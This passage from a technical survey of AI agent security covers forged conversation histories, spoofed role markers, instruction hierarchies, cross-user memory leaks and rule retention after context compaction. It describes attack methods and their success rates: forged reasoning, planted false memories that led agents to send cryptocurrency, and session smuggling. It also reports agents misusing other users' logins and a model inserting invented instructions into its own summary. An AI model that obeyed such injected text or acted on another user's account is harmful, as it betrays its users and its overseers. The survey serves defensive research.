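Russinovich and Salem report no baseline, so the effect of the forged history is unclear. One task was a foul-mouthed rant about inflation, which some models might have written on request. Counting the best of five attempts also raises the success rates, since an attack that works one time in five would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time. However, most tasks succeeded on the first attempt. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a false history. It found that an attack worked much better as separate conversation turns than as one long message with the same content.

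In these experiments, the user forges the history to get past trained refusals. Standing rules are at risk when someone else can alter the history. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues at Princeton tested this in *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) on two web-browsing agents, both using GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses each step from the user's goal and a record of earlier steps, while Agent-E first writes a plan and checks its progress against it. The attacker could add text to the stored history or plan, but could not change the user's request, the system prompt or the web pages. On 45 browsing tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site.

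Without defences, altering the agent's context worked more than 80% of the time, as did ordinary prompt injection through web pages. The researchers then marked web content as data and added safety guidance to the system prompt. Injection through web pages became much less successful, but context additions that led plausibly from the user's task to the attacker's goal still succeeded in 46% of cases with Agent-E and 63% with Browser-use. Additions unrelated to the task worked only 19% of the time on Browser-use.

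The defences were instructions to distrust web pages, but the false steps were in the agent's own plan or history. An agent can sometimes catch a false plan by checking it against other information. In a separate test on Agent-E, plans altered to fit the task changed the agent's answers in 94.7% of runs with opinion questions and 18.7% of runs with factual questions.

Write access to stored context is a strong assumption. Patlan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it through insecure storage on the user's device, a third-party cloud service or a compromised browser extension. An attacker with such access might be able to steal personal data without using the agent.

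A harness can also record the wrong speaker without any attacker, as Claude Code and Codex do when they insert compaction summaries as user messages. In September 2026, OpenAI described a training run in which a model ended its own summary with invented instructions, including that it did not answer to corporations or governments (Willison, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*). OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour and called such cases extremely rare. But a harness that inserts summaries as user messages would pass those instructions to the next call as if the user had written them.

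### Storing and signing the history

Russinovich and Salem propose that the provider keep the history on its own servers, so that the client sends only the new message. This costs storage for every conversation. Alternatively, the provider can sign each message and reject any history that fails the check. A simple version attaches a tag to each message:

tag = MAC(secret key, user, session, position, role, text)

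A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, called a tag, nobody can produce without the key. If someone rewrites an assistant reply or relabels a tool result as a user message, the tag no longer matches.

The tag has to cover the user and session as well as the text. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) likewise proposes binding each context to one user or agent. Otherwise, authentic text can be reused in the wrong conversation, as in an attack that Willison described in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were returning models' reasoning to clients in encrypted blocks, which clients could submit in other sessions, for other users and to other models. Researchers got one model to reason about leaking data and gave that reasoning to another model, which was then much more likely to follow the instructions in it. The attacks stopped working after the researchers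 reported them.

A valid signature shows that a message is unaltered, but the message may still be unsafe to obey. If a tool result contains a prompt injection, the harness will still correctly sign it as a tool result. Signing also conflicts with ordinary features of chat programs, such as editing prompts, regenerating replies and branching off from earlier points. As *VCT* (2026) notes, these features make it ambiguous which history is the true one. Developers also write invented exchanges to show a model the style they want, and a server that rejected all unsigned turns would block these too.

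### Correct labels, wrong speaker

Using probes, Ye and colleagues found evidence that style can outweigh role markers inside a model. To test whether this affects behaviour, they imitated the reasoning that models write before they answer, and added it to harmful requests. The forged reasoning raised the requests' success rate from at most 4% to over 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models.

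In another test, agents had a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets. An ordinary injection made the agent upload the file in at most 2% of runs, except for one model, which uploaded it in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered, and absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the reasoning style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the models mistook the forgeries for their own reasoning, although the rewriting may have changed more than the style.

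In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) instead placed forged role markers in tool results, so that a planted instruction looked like a new message from the user. The table shows average attack success on six open models.

| Attack | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text injection | 5% | 15% |
| Injection with forged role markers | 32% | 46% |

The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through tool results, forged markers raised success from 0% to 57% for GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Markers borrowed from other models also raised success against closed models, whose own templates are secret. On AgentDojo, markers from gpt-oss raised success against GPT-4o from 6% to 40%, but the best borrowed markers raised it only from 8% to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

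### Style or structure?

A model may refuse a planted instruction because it detects that the user didn't write it, or because it would refuse that request from anyone. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two reasons in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* by also sending each malicious request as a genuine user message. They used AgentDojo's office tasks, with injections that imitated both the user's style and the role markers.

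| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the forged user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 obeyed the real user less often than any other model did, but it obeyed the forged user as often as the real one. Its caution came from the content of the requests. In a second test, the planted tasks were as harmless as the user's own, and the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

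The same model did much better when a separate classifier reviewed its actions before they ran. Willison reports an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, run in a Claude Code mode with this check, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Edelman and colleagues tested models without such a check and let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, including ones that some real tools would filter. Both results can be true, because a model can misidentify the speaker in a product that still blocks the harmful action.

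Edelman and colleagues also tested style and structure separately by asking models whether a passage came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but failed when the markers were forged. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that style overrides labels therefore describes some models better than others.

Training a model to resist one kind of forgery, misleading content or forged markers, may not help with the other. Qwen3.5-27B initially failed on both. It still failed on forged markers in Qwen's own format after training against misleading content, and training against forged markers did not improve its handling of misleading content.

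### Filtering reserved tokens

A genuine role marker contains a reserved token, such as token 200006 in gpt-oss. If the software converted an email to tokens the same way it converts the template, a sender could type the marker's text and produce the reserved token, and the model could not tell the forged message from a real one. The software must therefore convert that text to several ordinary tokens when it appears in an email.

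With that protection in place, a model can identify the speaker by a simple rule, which is to find the last reserved token that opened a message and read the role after it. Edelman and colleagues note that even a two-layer model could implement this rule. But in ordinary training conversations, the style, the apparent structure and the reserved tokens all indicate the same speaker, so a model that relies on style or lookalike markers also gets the right answer, and fails only when someone makes these cues conflict.

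A harness can also delete lookalike markers from tool results, but a filter that searches for exact matches is easy to evade. When Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in their markers, the attacks still did better than plain-text injection on all three models tested.

The server can also detect forgeries by using its record of each token's true role. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether each token belonged to a tool result. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as something else, the server can raise an alarm. This method separated attacks from clean inputs almost perfectly, wrongly flagging less than 1% of the clean ones. The probe requires access to the model's internals and detects only impersonation, so it would miss an injection that isn't disguised as a user message. Asking the model who wrote a passage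 was less reliable because an attacker could add an instruction to give the wrong answer.

### The instruction hierarchy

Identifying the speaker is useful only if the model also knows how much authority that speaker has. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define OpenAI's instruction hierarchy as system, then developer, then user, then tool. Starting from all possible responses, the model goes down the list and narrows the set at each role:

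new set = old set ∩ responses that the role permits

If nothing would be left, the model ignores that role's instruction and keeps the old set. Here is how this works for three possible responses from the email assistant:

| Response | Developer: ask before deleting | User: clear out newsletters | Message 17: forward the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the newsletters | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
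| Delete them at once | Not permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Ask about them and forward the mailbox | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Taken literally, the formula selects the last response, which is what the attacker wants. The planted instruction adds an action without contradicting anything above it. Guo and colleagues classify tool results as untrusted, but the hierarchy needs a separate rule for this. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) supplies one by treating tool results as information and giving the instructions in them no authority of their own.

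Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy using conflicting instructions that another model kept rewriting to defeat it. A program checked each answer. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human attackers who could keep refining their attempts succeeded on 36% of tasks before training and 12% afterwards. The trained model did slightly worse on a measure of users' preferences, and an attacking model trained specifically against it became steadily more successful.

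### Do models respect the hierarchy?

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. The table shows how often some of these configurations followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
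| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models nearly always passed McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, but a high score on it doesn't show that a model can recognise a forged user. Some of the benchmark's injections used formatting that resembled a message boundary, which lowered average compliance from 75.4% to 69.6%, though this formatting may have been less convincing than an imitation of the model's own markers. GPT-5.4 obeyed Edelman and colleagues' forged users almost as often as real ones.

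Models resisted harmful instructions in tool results better than harmless ones. On average, they followed restrictions on disclosing information 80% of the time, but followed requirements about the answer's format or language only 50% of the time. A model that reliably tracked the speaker would ignore both harmful and harmless instructions in tool results. The gap fits Ye and colleagues' view that current models often recognise familiar attacks instead of identifying the source of an instruction.

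Adding a detailed warning about tool results to the system prompt raised average compliance from 63% to 76%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31% to 89%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35%. This qualifies an earlier result, cited in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), that stating the instruction hierarchy in the prompt does little.

Coding agents have more sources of instructions than the standard hierarchy covers. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested conflicts between these sources in 916 runs with nine older model versions. System prompts, project files and user instructions ranked equally high, above tool descriptions and skill files. The ranking is rough because the test used only four pairs of conflicting instructions, but it gives no sign that the system prompt outranks the user. Giving each instruction an explicit priority number doesn't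 fully solve the problem either, because models' behavior changes with the exact numbers even when their order stays the same, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026).

### A pasted transcript

Suppose the email assistant's user copies last month's transcript into a new session and asks the assistant to continue from there. The harness correctly labels everything as a user message, because the user sent it. The hierarchy gives all the lines the same authority, although three speakers wrote them.

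| Line in the transcript | Original speaker | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Never touch anything from my landlord." | User | Keep following it |
| "Yes, delete those 40." | User | Ask again before deleting anything else |
| "Next I'll send the invoices to your accountant." | Assistant | Check that the user still wants this |
| "Forward all invoices to this address." | A stranger, in an email | Do not follow it |

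McCauley and colleagues distinguish content supplied for a task from authority to direct it. A user who asks the assistant to continue authorises it to resume sorting the mail, but doesn't endorse every sentence in the pasted transcript. An assistant that ignored all instructions in pasted text would make the opposite mistake and drop the landlord rule, which the user never withdrew.

The names in the transcript are weak evidence of who wrote each line. A colleague may have supplied the transcript, in which case "User" means the colleague, or someone may have edited it. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested a similar confusion in five systems that store users' preferences. An attack that quoted a "user" in another person's post succeeded 94% of the time. When the software stated who the current user was and that quoted roles referred to other people, the success rate fell to 32%. The email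 assistant's harness could add a similar note to a pasted transcript, but should not rely on the note.

Reopening the original session from the server would restore the correct labels, and signatures could do the same for an exported copy. But neither would show whether an old approval still applies, such as the user's genuine "yes" to last month's 40 messages.

If the assistant has only the pasted text, it can treat it as a record of the earlier work, adopt its restrictions and ask before using any permission in it, because acting on a false permission may destroy mail. Obeying a restriction by mistake usually does little harm, but a forged rule against reporting suspicious messages would help an attacker. The assistant should therefore list the restrictions it has adopted when it asks the user to confirm the next deletion.

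## Session confusion: content that crosses between users and sessions

The email assistant's user copied last month's transcript into a new session on purpose. Text can also cross between sessions without the user's knowledge, even when every speaker label is correct. If one assistant serves a whole company, Ana's message may end up in Ben's context, still labeled "user".

A session is the history, identity and permissions that the harness assigns to one user's task. The model cannot identify which account its input came from, so keeping users' sessions separate depends on the databases, network connections and memory stores around it.

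### Faults in ordinary software

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a library that its servers used to fetch users' data from a cache. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, a server put requests in one queue and took replies from another. If it cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the second queue.

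If the server cancels Ana's request in this way and then uses the same connection for Ben, Ben's request receives Ana's reply. This usually caused an error, but the server accepted the leftover data if it was of the expected type. A change that OpenAI made early on 20 March sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

The first messages of new conversations may also have been visible to others. For 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, the bug may have exposed names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI describes a leak into what users saw, not into what the model read, but in an agent the same fault could put Ana's data into a tool result that the model then acts on. OpenAI repaired the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which would also catch mix-ups with other causes.

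A 2025 fault occurred closer to the model. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A company runs an MCP server that offers functions such as searching a user's tasks, and the harness can call these functions like any other tool.

Asana, a project-management software company, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and found a bug in it on 4 June. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed projects, tasks and other data to MCP users in other organisations. Asana had no indication that anyone had viewed such data, but it asked customers to delete any they found. The server stayed offline until 17 June. Jessica Lyons wrote in The Register that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error, and that the company did not say how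 many customers the bug affected.

Nobody has shown that an agent acted on another organisation's data in this case. If an agent had received such data, it would have come as a correctly labelled result from a trusted server, with nothing for a prompt-injection filter to flag.

### Reused session identifiers

Another 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-6515, let an attacker send text into someone else's session. It affected oatpp-mcp, a library for building MCP servers. These servers give each client a session identifier and use it to decide where to send replies. The client receives replies over one open connection and sends its requests separately, each with the identifier.

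In oatpp-mcp, the identifier was the memory address of the object that held the session. Computers reuse memory addresses after a program has freed them, which makes the following attack possible, as JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains:

1. The attacker opens and closes many sessions and records their identifiers.
2. A user connects, and the server gives the new session one of the same addresses.
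3. The attacker sends requests with that identifier.
4. The server sends the replies to the user's open connection.

Many clients accept only replies with an expected event number, but these numbers often count upwards, so the attacker can try many low ones. JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that returned the names of software packages. When the user asked for an image processing package, Claude presented the attacker's choice and dropped the genuine answer.

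The attacker gained some control over the session but could not read the replies, which went to the user. The attack also needed network access to the server, a particular connection method, and a server that could produce a harmful answer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the severity as medium (6.8 out of 10). GCVE's database entry (2025) records no exploitation, but that assessment dates from the day the flaw was published.

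JFrog recommends session identifiers with at least 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. An attacker who guessed a billion identifiers per second would need about 10¹⁶ years on average to match one of a million active sessions. Randomness doesn't help if the attacker steals an identifier, so the server should also check that each request comes from the account that opened the session.

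An attacker who is a legitimate participant in a session doesn't need to steal a session identifier. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated this in 2025 and named the attack agent session smuggling. When one agent gives a task to a remote agent, the two can exchange several messages before the remote agent answers. A malicious remote agent uses these messages to add instructions. In one test, follow-up messages from a remote research assistant led a financial assistant to disclose its chat history. In another, they led it to buy shares that the user had not ordered.

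Agent session smuggling is a prompt injection spread over several turns. The messages are in the right session and come from the expected agent, but that agent has no authority to order a purchase. A user who sees only the final answer would not notice the exchange that led to it.

### Memory shared between users

Many agents save notes from past sessions in a memory store and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. If several users share a store, one user's agent can retrieve another's notes even when every component works as designed. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination.

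*Whose Credential Is It?*, a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, measured how often content that crosses between users leads to harm. The study used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 99 fictional users, and put 763 of their past logins into one store. When the agent retrieved the five most relevant notes for a task, it received another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task required, but it rarely used one. DeepSeek Flash acted in another user's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described the earlier task, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user.

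So and colleagues separate the steps between retrieval and harm:

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(used, if exposed) × P(account changed, if used)

To study the second step, they replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login, listed under a heading that described the records as the user's own. Seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 31 runs and changed the other user's account in 15 of those, so the probability of harm was 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. The researchers designed this as a high-risk case, so these rates don't show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

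The wording of the note had a large effect. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other user's account.

| How the memory presents the other user's login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No owner named | 31 | 31 |
| No owner named, with a rule to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| Owner named at the end of the line | 23 | 28 |
| Owner named at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |
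| Current user wrongly named as owner, at the start of the line | 32 | 30 |
| No owner named, with the user's own login also in memory | 1 | 0 |

In a separate comparison, where each note was a sentence about an earlier session, adding the owner's name to the note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305. The names worked just as well when the usernames were phone numbers, so the models were not simply matching names with usernames.

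For both models in the table, a name at the start of the line prevented far more misuse than a general rule in the instructions. A wrong name removed the protection, so the harness should take the owner's name from the authenticated login when it saves the note. Working out the owner later is unreliable. A model given the full list of users identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but none of those where the username was a phone number.

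Tests that check only whether the agent finished the task can miss these mistakes. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's account. In one of them, DeepSeek used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for.

Labelling information with its owner may protect preferences less well than it protects logins. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received preferences labelled by user and were instructed to prioritise the current user's. Even so, in some cases a coding agent adopted another user's naming convention and broke the current user's rule. Another user's coding style can look like useful advice, whereas a login plainly belongs to one account. The experiment also allowed agents to treat other users' preferences as weak hints in some tasks, which leaves more room for error.

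Storing each user's notes separately prevents the problem at its source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which any one of three measures could block this kind of leak: a separate store for each user, a filter on recorded ownership, or an ownership check on the retrieved text. Separate stores also remove the benefit of shared memory, since the agent can no longer use what it learned from solving Ana's problem to help Ben.

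### Memory carried from an earlier session

An attacker can use a memory store to affect a future session. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They first tried an ordinary injection, a reply on X that asked the agent to transfer a small amount of ether, and the agent sent real money. This attack stopped working when the researchers marked replies as data and told the model not to follow instructions in them.

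They then planted a false memory. On Discord, the attacker posted a message containing an invented history, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, and ending with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but ElizaOS saved the whole message in a memory shared across platforms and users. When another user requested a transfer in a later session on X, the forged history from that memory led the agent to send the test currency to the attacker's address.

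The researchers also compared the two kinds of attack on a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks. As models became more capable, the success rate of ordinary injections fell almost to zero, while false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model, from early 2025. Part of the gap may come from placement, since the ordinary injections appeared in tool results and the false memories appeared next to the user's request. The benchmark started with the false memory already stored, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could plant one.

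Additional training lowered the success rate of false-memory attacks on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 85.1% to 1.7% on simple one-step tasks. The training examples included similar attacks, so other kinds might still work.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studied text that an attacker plants during one request and that takes effect during a later one. It compared text stored in the session's history, in memory and in reusable skills, and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall. Agents that resisted attacks within a single request could still fail when the attack was split across requests, so a test limited to one request can make an agent look safer than it is.

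### Authority collapse

Even an accurate memory can give an agent permission it should not have. Suppose the email assistant's user gets an email from a stranger that mentions a new address for the user's accountant. The assistant saves "The accountant's address is …" without recording where it came from. A month later, the user asks it to send the invoices to the accountant, and it uses the address from the stranger's email as if the user had supplied it.

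*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of the source "authority collapse". It reports the failure in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, a figure cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). The figure is correct, but it counts a combination even if the failure was rare.

Zhan and colleagues tested each of seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. Each combination processed 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool result. Another model judged whether the resulting memory gave the claim too much authority when it came from such a source.

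This happened in 17.8% of cases on average, and in up to 44.3% for individual combinations. The claim was missing from the memory in 74.0% of cases and appeared with its limits intact in only 8.2%. About two thirds of the claims that survived (17.8 of 26.0) gained authority. The one combination without a failure had kept none of the 350 claims, so its result is not evidence of a safer way to write memories.

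The researchers next gave seven models a memory and a request that depended on it. The table shows how often the models took the same action with and without the source's authorisation.

| What the model received | Action not authorised | Action authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
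| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in words and a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models could not distinguish the two cases. The general warning made them act less often in both cases. Only the label stopped most of the unauthorised actions without reducing the authorised ones.

In a complete system that predicted its own labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the success rate on authorised tasks hardly changed. Shah and Kathrotia say that labels eliminated the unauthorised actions, which is true of this one system, built from models that had done well in earlier tests. Across all seven models, some unauthorised actions remained even when every label was correct.

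The labels also depend on the role markers. Zhan and colleagues treat user messages as authorised and tool results as unendorsed. A harness that stores a compaction summary as a user message would therefore authorise anything the summary repeats from a stranger's email. In a shared store, the label also needs to identify the user, because a genuine instruction from Ana doesn't authorise anything in Ben's account.

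### An agent that suddenly discusses another product

In April 2026, a Gemini agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity stopped discussing code with a developer and began explaining how to connect a phone to a Tesla Model 3. When the developer asked why, the agent replied that its system prompt had temporarily changed to rules for a Tesla assistant, and that it had received a request about using a phone as a car key. The developer posted this on Google's forum as *Security isue Instruction Override / Prompt Injection* (2026), with a bug report the agent had written.

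Another customer's session appears to have leaked into this one, but at least five explanations are possible, and each would leave different records. The only evidence that the system prompt changed is the agent's own account, and a model asked to explain a strange answer can generate a plausible but false explanation.

| Explanation | Exact input to the model | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
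| Another customer's text entered the session | Contains the Tesla rules | The same text in another customer's session or memory |
| A page or file contained the rules | Contains the Tesla rules in a tool result | The page or file that the agent opened |
| The server delivered another customer's answer | No Tesla rules | A difference between the answer the model produced and the one the user received |
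| The model server reused data from another session | No Tesla rules | An identifier for cached data that belongs to another session |
| The model invented the topic | No Tesla rules | Matching identifiers throughout, and no other source |

The input log has to come from the model server, because a harness log could look normal if the mix-up happened after the harness sent its request. Investigators also need the input for the first Tesla answer, because the agent's later explanation, like OpenClaw's apology, came when the mistake was already in its context.

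A complete log of the text can still lack evidence of the fourth explanation, because model servers also reuse stored calculations. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which calculations left over from an abandoned part of a session changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text of that part was no longer in the request. The log should therefore identify the cached data as well as the text, although the test did not involve two customers.

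Ordinary logs often lack the information to trace such a failure. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record the source, session and responsible user of each piece of text whenever it moves, such as from a web page into the context or from the context into memory. In 120 runs with deliberate faults, their full records identified the step that caused the failure 98.3% of the time, versus 10.8% for standard activity logs and 16.7% for logs of tool calls. Removing the links between each text and its source from the full records lowered their figure to 48.3%. The researchers designed both the faults and the records, and none of the faults was a leak between customers, so the method may work less well on the Tesla case.

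Searching other customers' sessions for the Tesla rules would raise a privacy problem. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing some identifiers as keyed hashes, which are the same for identical inputs. If a provider stored a keyed hash of each piece of text, it could look for an exact copy of the rules without reading anyone's conversation. The search would miss a paraphrase, so it would have to use the text from the input log rather than the agent's later quotation.

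The forum post includes none of these records. The developer could check whether a project file or web page mentioned Tesla, but only Google could compare the model's input and output with those of other sessions.

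## Keeping rules in the context and enforcing them outside it

The email assistant can delete mail without asking because the rule requiring it to ask is missing from the context, or because the model calls the deletion tool despite the rule. Reinserting the rule fixes only the first problem. Keeping hostile email out of the context, or steering the model's attention towards the rule, makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A guarantee requires the harness to block any deletion call the user hasn't approved.

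### Reinserting the rule

A harness can keep its own copy of each standing rule and add it to the context at intervals. Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, stores the rules in a buffer that compaction never alters. After each compaction, the harness inserts the rules word for word and checks that the new context contains them.

The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. In Chen's main test, it reduced violations after compaction from 30% to 0% across the seven models, and the rate stayed at 0% under the fixed attacks on the summary. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history.

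Pinning should help most in long jobs, because a pinned rule always comes from the original, however many times the context is compacted. Without pinning, violations in Chen's tests rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. A general warning to treat outside content as untrusted data did not help, since it cannot restore a rule that the summary has already dropped.

An agent can still break a rule that the harness has restored, as some did in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. Pinning also doesn't reduce dilution between compactions, which may be hundreds of calls apart. A harness could repeat the rule at the end of every call, but if it left the old copies in place, a 47-token rule would add 14,100 tokens to the history over 300 calls.

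### Deciding what counts as a rule

Pinning requires a list of rules. Developers can write their rules in advance, but users mention theirs in passing, and Chen excludes constraints that the harness cannot quote as a rule. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor to find users' rules. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives the message, the assistant's previous reply (to make sense of phrases like "do that from now on") and the rules collected so far. It judges whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and discards doubtful cases. The harness adds each new rule to a registry as a single sentence and appends the registry to every summary.

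| History | Rules kept by the summary | Rules kept by the registry | Answers that obey, summary alone | Answers that obey, with registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

These are averages over several compactors. The test probably overstates the extractor's accuracy, because its rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it obvious that they apply beyond a single request. Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", had no such phrase and followed a request about one inbox. The extractor might have taken it for part of that request and discarded it. The extractor was also worst at catching limits on actions, the type of rule that protects an inbox, catching 88% on average and 83% in chats. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the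 extractor registered something that was not a rule, such as a one-off request for a short answer.

Users also change or withdraw their rules, but the extractor only adds them. If the email assistant's user first says "always ask before deleting" and later "newsletters can go without asking", the registry may contain both sentences and no indication of which applies. The harness needs to record which instruction replaced which. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that tracks which permissions depend on which part of the user's request. When the user revises one part, the system revokes only the permissions that depended on it. This improved both safety and task success with three models on two tasks.

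A forged rule can also enter the registry. Extracting rules only from user messages excludes text in a stranger's email, but a pasted transcript or a compaction summary may reach the extractor as a user message. If a rule such as "never report suspicious messages" entered this way, the harness would restore it after every compaction. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting rules from the user's messages before the agent reads any outside content. Santos-Grueiro argues that a rule's authority must come from the harness's record of its source. A classifier may determine whether a rule is relevant, but must not give it authority.

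An attacker can also try to cancel a genuine rule. Chen wrote a fake notice in which the operator replaced the pinned policies, and added it to the recent part of the context, which compaction had not summarised. Violations rose from 0% to 17%. They still reached 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. Chen concludes that genuine rule changes must come through a channel outside the text the model reads. The email assistant could have a settings page where only the logged-in user could change the stored rule. The harness would then always restore the right rule, but the fake notice might still persuade the model to ignore it.

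### Stopping when the rules do not fit

An agent with hundreds of company rules may not have room for all of them. Exact replay with preflight handles this by selecting every rule that could apply to the available tools, copying each one word for word, and checking before the call that

tokens in the applicable rules ≤ tokens reserved for rules

If the harness reserves 2,000 tokens for rules, 40 rules of 45 tokens each take 1,800 and fit. Fifty such rules take 2,250 and exceed the limit, so the harness does not call the model. It can instead split the task, request more space, refer the task to a person or block all external actions.

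Santos-Grueiro compared ways of assembling the context in 48 cases designed to strain the space for rules.

| Method | Continued with rules missing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of applicable rules, no check | 25 | 0 |
| The same, with some extra space | 20 | 0 |
| Replay of applicable rules, with check | 0 | 25 |
| Replay of all rules, with check | 0 | 48 |
| ControlCapsule, compact | 0 | 27 |
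| ControlCapsule, verbose | 0 | 31 |

ControlCapsule, Santos-Grueiro's more elaborate design, gives each rule an identifier, an issuer and a fixed reference to what the rule covers. It also logs which rules reached the model and checks the model's proposed actions against them. The extra labels take space, so the compact version stopped in two cases where the plain rules would have fitted, and the verbose version in six. Santos-Grueiro reports no measured advantage over plain replay with the check. The fixed references may still be useful, because "never delete the second message" would refer to the same email however the harness sorted the list. The comparison covers only the assembled text, not how a model would have acted on it.

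The email assistant has two short rules, so it would almost never fail this check. It could still fail in another way if it had the full text of a rule but nobody had selected that rule as applicable.

### What some agent products preserve

Products differ in which rules they bring back. According to Chen, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenCode both preserve system messages, but this does not protect rules in the conversation or in memory.

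Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw runs an extra turn in which the model can save notes to files on disk while the full history is still available, as codepointer describes in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, an undated walkthrough of its code. But the model chooses what to save, so it can overlook a rule here just as it can in a summary. According to the walkthrough, these files load into future sessions, so a saved rule may come back too late for the job in which the user stated it.

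OpenClaw also loads files at startup that describe the agent's personality and the user's preferences, and shortens any that are too long. It uses 70% of the allowed length for text from the start of the file and 20% for text from the end. If a file is twice the allowed length, everything between 35% and 90% of the way through is cut. A user who keeps the landlord rule in such a file should put it near the top.

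### Keeping outside text out of the main context

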